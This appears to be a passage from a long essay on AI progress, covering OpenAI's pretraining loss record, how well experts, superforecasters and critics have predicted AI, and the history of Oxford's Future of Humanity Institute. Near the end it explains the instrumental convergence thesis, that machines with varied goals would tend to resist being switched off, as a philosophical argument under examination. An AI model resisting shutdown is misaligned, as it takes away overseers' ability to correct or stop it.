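Better data may also account for much of what people call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Improved data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for improved models. Their runs were tiny by industry standards, so the proportions may differ for the largest systems. If they do not, the future of r depends heavily on whether AI can keep producing better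 data as well as better algorithms.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published some of the best evidence so far on the pace of improvement. AI companies first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and later train it to solve problems and follow instructions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that pretraining produces most of the intelligence that later methods use, and he proposes perplexity as a shared measure of that intelligence.

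Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, known as pretraining loss.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, analyzes OpenAI's figures for 13 models that the company tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the annual decline in perplexity rose from about 2 percent to about 14 percent. The acceleration is striking because the usual scaling laws predict smaller and smaller reductions in loss for each additional unit of computing.

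The figure of seven is high partly because it compares the recent pace with a slow period. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) similarly mentioned reports that larger pretraining runs had brought disappointing returns. The recent pace is only three to four times as fast as the average for the whole record.

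Some of the change could also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried about this, though the blog doubts it. During the period, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, and it admits that the sample of code was small.

### Feedback, a backlog or more money?

People would expect loss to fall faster if AI had begun to speed up its own development, but also if OpenAI had fixed an old problem or simply spent more. Only the first would be evidence that p is above 1.

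There is a strong case that progress sped up because OpenAI solved an old problem. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems, applied two years of mostly human ideas together, and then used computing power it previously couldn't use well. That would speed up progress sharply without any runaway process.

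Other measures also suggest that progress comes in separate jumps. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI ability at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress was linear on the fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist later compared AI companies' rates of progress using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's rate roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. After that one speedup, each company improved at a fairly constant rate. If AI had been compounding its own progress, progress at the leading edge should have sped up repeatedly. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's jump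 came from the same change in training methods as OpenAI's, made later. The data are sparse, but this explanation fits them without assuming that AI sped up its own progress.

Pretraining loss and measured ability can also change independently. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve but stressed that loss does not reflect this stage.

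Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's perplexity broke from its trend while two broader indexes of capability did not. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Whatever the reason, a sevenfold change in the slope of loss does not imply a sevenfold change in the growth of intelligence.

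A loss curve cannot show a literal explosion. It has to flatten eventually because perplexity cannot fall below 1, the value a model would reach if it predicted every piece of text with certainty. To estimate p from the curve, somebody would need to know how much better at AI research a model becomes when its loss falls by a given amount. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

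The most likely explanation for the 2026 record is therefore a one-off jump as OpenAI caught up, enlarged by investment in computing. AI probably helped, since it was already writing software for the company, but we cannot tell from the record how much it contributed relative to people and chips. Cotra and Denain fit the data with two straight lines, the second of which represents a new constant pace. If p were above 1, growth would keep getting faster, but less than a year of data after the break is too little to tell whether it will.

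A better test would hold the number of people and chips fixed and measure whether more capable AI speeds up research. METR came closer to this when it examined Anthropic from the inside, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about what it meant.

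## Who has predicted AI well: experts, forecasters and critics compared

Nobody can yet tell from growth curves whether there will be an intelligence explosion, so most readers rely on someone else's judgment, and they tend to choose whose by credentials. A professor of computer science seems a better guide than a journalist, and a forecaster with a good record on elections may seem better than both. These credentials are useful here only if the people who hold them have predicted AI more accurately than other people.

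### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to check how well people have predicted AI. Stuart Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kaj Sotala at the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, so this criticism came from the advocates' own side. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers at Sotala's institute, had searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

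The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave a 50 percent chance, or the median date from a group. If someone had given a date only for partial AI or only for superintelligence, he used that date unadjusted. The method is crude, but he published the list so that others could redo the conversions.

Many of the predicted dates were fifty years apart. Forecasters also seemed to favor putting human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found this in 21 of the 62 predictions they counted as expert (34 percent) and 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert (39 percent). Fifteen predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there seem to be no experts on when human-level AI will arrive.

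People still quote that conclusion, but the comparison between experts and non-experts rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It had a column for how the forecaster arrived at the date, and one possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant an expert's intuition without further argument. Exactly 62 predictions had that label. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appear in both groups because they gave reasons on some occasions and not on others. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

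Grace did not have time to reclassify everyone, but Armstrong recounted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation.

| Group | Human-level AI 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. People trying to build general intelligence expected it about as soon as futurists did, while other AI researchers expected it later. This may be partly because of who enters each field, since someone who thinks general intelligence is two centuries away is unlikely to spend a career on it. The table compares how soon people expected AI, not how accurate they were.

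Another weakness of the comparison with past failures is that failed forecasts are bound to be mostly short-range, whoever made them. A forecast made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 if its target date was 1990, but not if it was 2050.

Even if both objections are right, forecasters still disagree. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, the people who predicted 1990 and the people who predicted 2090 will all have been badly wrong, whatever their jobs. This is a reason to distrust any confident prediction of a single date, including a distant one.

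Armstrong and Sotala also had reason to expect poor forecasts before they looked at any. Psychologists have found that experts do well when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right, and neither condition holds for forecasting human-level AI.

The kind of work that remains also matters. Armstrong and Sotala thought people could predict "grind", such as the steady work of chip engineers, much better than "insight". Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. They thought its age hinted that nobody was about to solve it, but that any such estimate needed a wide margin of error. Researchers proved it with AI in November 2026.

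### Just in time for the forecaster

If people predict superintelligence because they hope it will save them from death, they should choose dates within their lifetimes. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would upload their minds into computers. She compared their dates with the years they would turn seventy, and the two matched well. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine generalized this into the "Maes-Garreau law", named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that hopeful predictions about technology tend to fall at the latest date the forecaster could live to see.

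Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions they collected. Only 12, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The misread column does not affect this result, because the test did not separate experts from non-experts.

The result is evidence against Kelly's law, but not against the looser claim that people expect the event within their own lifetimes. A forty-year-old who says "twenty years" expects to see it at sixty, so her forecast counts against the law, even though it may comfort her just as much. A sixty-five-year-old who makes the same forecast will seem to confirm the law, though he may only be repeating a popular number.

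Individual cases don't settle the matter either. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, so his dates fit his hope of living to see the Singularity. Vinge's thirty-year forecast period also ended within his lifetime, about a year before he died in March 2024, but he was predicting possible human extinction, which was little comfort to him.

### What surveys of AI researchers measure

People who publish a predicted date usually have strong views about it, but a survey can also reach researchers who would never have volunteered one. Grace's organization, AI Impacts, has run several such surveys, which ask about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans.

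In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2047, while the median for full automation was 2116. Yet full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better than people can also do every occupation better. AI Impacts put the two questions to different researchers, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But the difference in wording shifted the median by 69 years, which is more than the gap between many advocates and many critics. The surveys probably measure researchers' general impression of how far away such machines are, rather than worked-out forecasts.

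Expert forecasts have also changed quickly. In Bostrom and Müller's survey of 2012 and 2013, the median expert gave an even chance of AI by 2040 to 2050, but the machine only had to match a typical person in most professions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that the median for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later, and the median for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. It was reasonable for experts to revise their forecasts in response, but if one year's news can move a date by 13 years, the earlier date did not deserve much trust.

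Researchers also disagree about what is missing. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76 percent of 475 researchers in a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. The question was about whether a method would work, so the answers don't show when the respondents expect AGI. A researcher could think that AGI needs one more invention and expect that invention next year. Critics still often cite such figures as evidence that AGI is far away.

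The newest survey does not settle the date either. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers questioned favor slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That could be because they think superintelligence is close or because they worry about existing machines. Later in November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. But journalists choose experts with a story in mind, not at random, and saying that something might happen is compatible with quite a low probability.

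### Knowing AI and knowing how to forecast

A heart surgeon knows far more about hearts than an actuary, but the actuary may be better at estimating how many of the surgeon's patients will be alive in ten years, because she has records of thousands of similar patients and practice in turning them into probabilities. AI researchers are like the surgeon, while superforecasters are more like the actuary. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on politics and world events.

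Sarma and colleagues make this distinction in a review for RAND. They say nobody has an empirical basis for weighting one skill against the other when forecasting AGI. AGI would happen only once and has not happened yet, so neither group has a record of predicting it. A forecaster may also be very good at predicting next year's test scores but poor at predicting when machines will match people's general abilities.

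Forecasters who rely on past records have less of an advantage in predicting AGI, because there are no records of earlier civilizations building it. AI experts have less of an advantage too, because they can understand how today's systems work without knowing what somebody will invent in 2035.

The review also repeats Armstrong and Sotala's claim that expert predictions were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts, ten years after Grace had shown where that claim came from. Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it. The mistake does not undermine the argument about unscored forecasts, but a well-known institution's name does not guarantee that someone has checked the underlying data.

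### Forecasters against the record

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but people have also forecast many smaller steps towards it. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. By 2025 its organizers knew the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions, including four about AI's performance on difficult tests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

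| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

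Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. The experts gave the four results probabilities 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so together they are probably only slightly stronger evidence than one alone. If they were independent, the combined evidence would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios.

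The superforecasters may have relied on their habit of expecting less change than enthusiasts do, which usually works. It would have helped them with green technology, where both they and the experts were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate over all the questions, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing forecasters from a particular group. These results give some support to those who doubt that either credential should settle an argument about AI.

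People with fewer credentials can also do well over a short period. About the beginning of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of that year. Most had heard of the survey through a newsletter or social media. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of all the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so a critic might have expected them to exaggerate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives these results:

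| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, problems from real software projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
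| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were very close on mathematics, but they overestimated progress in software and underestimated it in hacking. They were much worse at predicting how the world would respond, expecting about half the actual revenue and more than three times the actual public concern. These forecasts looked only one year ahead, so comparing them with the 2022 tournament would be unfair. Some forecasters may also have seen the recent news that OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath record to 24 percent.

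Company leaders' recent forecasts have held up surprisingly well, even though they have the most obvious reason to exaggerate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He writes that readers would have done "pretty well" by assuming that whatever a leader promised in six months would take between six and eighteen. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

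This evidence weakens the case for dismissing a forecast because the forecaster is selling something, but it covers only one period. When progress is fast, the most enthusiastic people are bound to look like good forecasters, just as estate agents do in a year when house prices jump. A record over several decades would be much more informative, and AI company leaders do not have one yet.

### Where the forecasts stand now

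The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. In April and May 2026 it asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance of this happening by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. At least on this question, superforecasters as a group are no longer more skeptical than experts.

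Even these forecasts may be too slow. When the survey opened, the best system could manage tasks of 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. METR announced a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The same panel expects AGI much later. The institute defined it as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters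 also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

"Experts expect AGI in 2050" would be a misleading summary, because the date leaves out the 20 percent chance that it does not come this century. Multiplying 80 percent by 50 percent gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. By 2065 it is about 60 percent, so the overall even chance falls somewhere between those years. (This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.)

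Forecasters can also be unclear about what a probability refers to. After *Introducing LEAP* (2025) launched the panel, critics noticed that the institute had reported a 23 percent probability of a rapid-progress scenario by 2030, when it had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario came closest to the truth. An expert might be almost certain that rapid progress will not happen and still expect 23 percent of her colleagues to say it did. The institute corrected its report.

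Other groups expect AI sooner. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues point out that the site uses an easier definition of AGI than most. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months because coding systems had improved faster than he expected.

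Most of these revisions have been towards earlier dates, but that trend alone doesn't justify expecting more revisions in the same direction. If forecasters knew that next year's news would make them say 2040 instead of 2050, they should say 2040 now. The revisions suggest that people were too slow to learn from the progress they had already seen. In 2025 a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI at most a 30 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous questions in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis.

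### Advocates and critics scored

The best-known advocates and critics did not enter tournaments, but readers can now compare their claims with events. Good's first date comes from a 1962 essay. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter in Becker's book, quotes it along with Good's estimate that the machine would cost about 500 million dollars. The researchers in the last row are those described in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence* (2016), in which a computer scientist explained why his field was not taking Bostrom's warnings more seriously.

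| Who and when | Claim | Record by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | A computer able to design a better one, and so an explosion in science, by 1978 | Neither came by 1978 | Wrong |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do any work a man can do within twenty years | No machine could in 1985, and none can now | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and in any case probably by 2030 | No superintelligence by 2023 | Thirty-year date wrong, later limit open |
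| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level machines by 2029 | AI does much professional work, but not all of it, and robots lag behind | Open |
| Scaruffi, 2013 | No software can write other software, and machines are not "remotely close" to fixing a bug | AI writes software for a living, and solved four-fifths of the SWE-Bench problems by the end of 2025 | True when written, but soon out of date |
| Scaruffi, 2013 | Cars cannot drive without human help, and machines have made almost no progress towards crossing a street without a traffic light | Driverless taxis have carried the public since 2020, and small delivery robots cross roads mostly on their own | Wrong |
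| Scaruffi, 2013 | Machines that can read a novel in 50 or 100 years | Language models can take in a whole novel and discuss it | Wrong by decades |
| Scaruffi, 2013 | A robot that plays decent football in 3450 | Humanoid robots play without human control, but badly | Open, but the date looks far too late |
| Carrico, 2013 | AI's champions have "always only failed" when they expected it soon | Fair about the early dates, but AI then improved very quickly | Right about the past, a poor guide to the next decade |
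| Many AI researchers, 2016 | Essential components of a superintelligence are still missing | Researchers found important new ones in 2017 and 2024, and more may be missing | Probably right, but gave no date |

The advocates' wrong dates were too early, and most of the critics' wrong claims underestimated AI. Simon's deadline passed 41 years ago. Scaruffi quoted Simon's prediction in 2013 and wrote that he had seen nothing to make it more accurate. That was a fair comment on Simon, but Scaruffi seems to have concluded that progress in AI would stay slow because it had been slow for fifty years.

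Some of these scores depend on interpretation. Scaruffi's description of software and bugs in 2013 was mostly right, but he was wrong to suggest that such machines were a long way off. He was less accurate about cars. He wrote that none had driven "even one meter without help from humans", but five driverless vehicles had completed a desert course of more than 130 miles in 2005. He also doubted whether a machine that read a novel would understand it, and people still argue about that.

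Of Scaruffi's claims, the one about football has held up best so far. He suspected that machines were very far from playing "in any meaningful way" with six-year-olds. In June 2025, teams of humanoid robots played three-a-side matches in Beijing without human control. They sometimes scored, but they also fell over, and staff carried some off on stretchers. A six-year-old would probably still beat them. But robots went from barely walking to scoring goals in about a decade, so the estimate of fourteen centuries seems very long.

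Carrico did not expect Moore's law to produce superintelligence any time soon, and thirteen years later there is still none. But faster chips mattered much more than his comparison to a growing pile of abacuses suggested, because they let researchers train neural networks that earlier computers could not have handled.

The researchers of 2016 were right that something was missing, but it appeared sooner than their relaxed attitude suggested. In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and in 2024 OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model. Prospect acknowledged that most researchers had dismissed the work that led to modern neural networks until a few people made it succeed. The few who were right were AI researchers too, so an outsider could not have used a degree in the subject to decide whom to believe.

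People remember the boldest predictions, so famous ones are not a fair sample of anybody's views. Kurzweil's record is better than the table suggests. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, which happened in 1997. But he also predicted in 2009 that technology could restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024. His record also gives a good reason not to let forecasters score their own predictions. In 2010 he rated his as 86 percent accurate, while some outside estimates were much lower, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*.

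At least once, a critic has also predicted AI better than the experts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases, including that of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In 1965, the year of Simon's prediction, Dreyfus argued that AI researchers had mistaken some early successes for steps towards general intelligence and would soon get stuck. Anyone judging by credentials would have trusted Simon, a founder of AI who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, over Dreyfus, who had no standing in computer science. But Dreyfus's account of the next twenty years was much more accurate.

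### Does a good score carry over to superintelligence?

The people who predicted test scores well disagree about the long run, so readers can't look to them for a shared view of superintelligence. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about the risk of human extinction. In the survey for 2025, forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

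One reason is that people who agree about the next test result can still disagree about what it means. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize. Their AGI forecasts differ by decades, largely because Erdil thinks the tests are a worse guide to real progress towards AGI than Lifland does. Both welcome a score of 40.7 percent on FrontierMath, but it doesn't change either one's forecast.

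The table of advocates and critics has the same limit. It is strong evidence against the claim that machines cannot write software or read a book, but it does not test the growth premise, because a machine could do such tasks well without being able to design a better machine.

Scaruffi's and Carrico's poor scores also don't refute what critics have said about society. Carrico's complaint that bankers hide behind their trading programs does not depend on how fast AI improves. Faster progress may make it more serious, because companies will have more decisions to blame on machines. The forecasters for 2025 were better at predicting AI test scores than revenue or public concern, so skill at predicting what machines can do may not extend to predicting what people will do with them.

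The next questions from the 2022 tournament come due in 2030. One is whether AGI will exist by then. Because people disagree about what counts as AGI, the organizers chose Nick Bostrom to decide. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that he would say it exists, and experts gave 9 percent.

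## Does a philosophy post lend forecasts unearned authority?

The tournament's organizers presumably chose Bostrom to judge whether AGI exists because he had been writing about the subject for more than twenty years. Many other people know only that he was a professor at Oxford. Critics suspect that this title has made his forecasts more persuasive than they deserve to be. Their complaint amounts to an argument:

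1. A university post signals that specialists have checked the holder's competence.
2. Specialists check philosophers for skill at philosophy, not at forecasting technology.
3. The public trusts a philosopher's forecasts because of the post.
4. So the forecasts have an authority that the philosopher has not earned.

Critics seldom spell this out, but Carrico relies on something similar when he writes about "pseudo-experts". The best test case is Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed from 2005 to 2024 and which gave several other forecasters an Oxford affiliation.

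### How Oxford came to house the institute

Bostrom arrived at Oxford in the early 2000s as a postdoctoral fellow in the philosophy faculty. He had already met James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology and was looking for research on the future to fund. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, its largest gift until then. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, staff liked to say that Oxford had seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner for donors. Bostrom had also made his case to the university's fundraising office. A small part of the gift funded a new institute for three years.

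*The Philosophy of the Future*, a notice on the widely read philosophy blog Leiter Reports, quoted the institute's plan to ask which parts of "the transhuman vision" were worth achieving. By 2008 the institute promised on its website only to bring "excellent scholarship" to "big picture questions", according to Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). This fits Carrico's remark that Bostrom's organizations became less openly transhumanist. Sandberg worked at the institute from 2006 until it closed, and he warns that his history is not unbiased.

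FHI therefore began because a rich man cared about its subject, not because Oxford's philosophers had decided that forecasting technology was part of philosophy. But the faculty did vet the institute's researchers. Its staff interviewed Sandberg, who explained some neuroscience and mentioned that he could design websites. Professors from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, and the early researchers felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognize. With only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, FHI produced 40 journal papers and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg admits that they did some of this work mainly to meet grant requirements.

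Most of FHI's early research was about the ethics of improving human abilities with drugs or technology. AI became the main subject after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival and the chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. The book's success brought in much more money. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. The foundation was inspired by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. At its peak FHI had about forty staff, who also studied pandemics, population ethics and the apparent absence of aliens.

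### Why Oxford closed it

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. Researchers left as their contracts ended, and a large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Former staff mostly blame bureaucracy. After everyone had approved one small grant, getting it into the institute's account took reading and writing 308 emails, and staff named that amount of work "the Oxford". During the pandemic a donor offered to pay for expanding FHI's Covid-19 forecasts worldwide, but the expansion never happened because the university could not easily accept money meant for outside software engineers.

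Some insiders blame the institute as well. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to run it, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used the wrong email system, traveled without risk assessments, and once left the faculty paying for a guest's forgotten SIM card. Ó hÉigeartaigh also recalled that when he worked there, a monthly meeting with the faculty's administrator solved most of the problems. In 2021 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that the institute neglected university politics.

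Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that philosophers wanted papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world". An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers had a low opinion of the institute. By then the institute was larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers.

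Outsiders often suspect that Oxford closed FHI because of a scandal. In January 2023 Bostrom apologized for a 1996 email in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. The university suspended him and investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Bostrom reports that, when Oxford closed the institute, it told him that the email had nothing to do with the decision and that the university lacked the capacity to manage FHI. The dates mostly support this, because the hiring freeze began more than two years before the apology. A commenter whom Oxford had consulted about the institute says in the forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday* that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before the scandal. The scandal may still have driven away any supporters FHI had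 left.

The most likely explanation is that the institute and the faculty wanted different things and both handled the disagreement badly. None of these accounts describes anyone at Oxford examining the forecasts and finding them wrong. In its statement, the university credited FHI with an "important contribution to this emerging field". Neither critics citing the closure nor advocates citing the nineteen years at Oxford can therefore claim the university's judgment on superintelligence. Oxford had accepted a donor's money, checked that the researchers were able academics, and given them offices.

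### What a philosophy faculty can check

A post in philosophy is good evidence that its holder can define terms, construct an argument and anticipate objections, but hardly any evidence that they can predict when a technology will be invented, because appointment panels do not ask candidates for a record of scored predictions. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible for FHI to hire senior people from outside philosophy, so the faculty's rules may have made the institute worse at understanding technology.

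How much this matters depends on the philosopher's claim. Bostrom has defended several kinds of claims, and philosophers are well placed to judge only some of them.

| Claim | What would support it | Who is trained to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| A highly intelligent machine could have a trivial or harmful goal | An argument that ability and goals can vary separately | Philosophers |
| Machines with very different goals would tend to resist being switched off | An argument about means and ends, and tests of real systems | Philosophers and AI researchers |
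| Superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI within years rather than decades | Evidence about how quickly research produces improvements | AI researchers and economists |
| Human-level AI has a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century | A record of accurate forecasts of this kind | Nobody yet |
| Reducing the risk of human extinction matters more than almost anything else | An ethical argument | Philosophers |

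Bostrom calls the first claim the orthogonality thesis. A chess program, for example, scores positions and searches for moves that lead to high scores. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same search will look just as skilfully for ways to lose. Making the program cleverer would not make it try to win. Under the second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, a machine whose goal is to cure malaria and one whose goal is to count grains of sand both have a reason to keep running, because either is unlikely to achieve its goal after someone turns it off.

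Philosophers assess arguments like these every day, and nobody needs a forecast to follow them. However, they show what could happen rather than what will. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel complains that people discuss arguments that disaster is possible as if they showed it to be likely. He also thinks the danger belongs mainly to machines built to maximize a reward, as the chess program maximizes its score. A machine that kept revising its goals as it learned might behave quite differently. Finding out which kind engineers will build requires looking at what they are doing.

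The credentials argument is strongest when a philosopher moves from arguing that something could happen to predicting that it probably will soon. A reader who was rightly impressed by the reasoning about goals may not notice that the prediction rests on different evidence.

Universities do not check AI professors for skill at forecasting either. In *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian (2015) reports that Tomaso Poggio of MIT said in an interview that machines would need at least another twenty years of basic research before they could describe an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "People shopping at an outdoor market". Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw. He knew far more than Bostrom about how computers process images, but that knowledge did not help him predict when they would be able to describe them.

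### "Undeserved credibility" in Phoenix

In February 2016 Bostrom spoke at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main professional body for AI researchers. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2016) recalls that no speaker in recent memory had been so controversial. In the version published in Prospect, he says several researchers complained on social media that the invitation had given Bostrom "an undeserved credibility". Others recommended an open mind, without endorsing Bostrom's ideas. Conitzer assumes that most people shrugged and went back to work.

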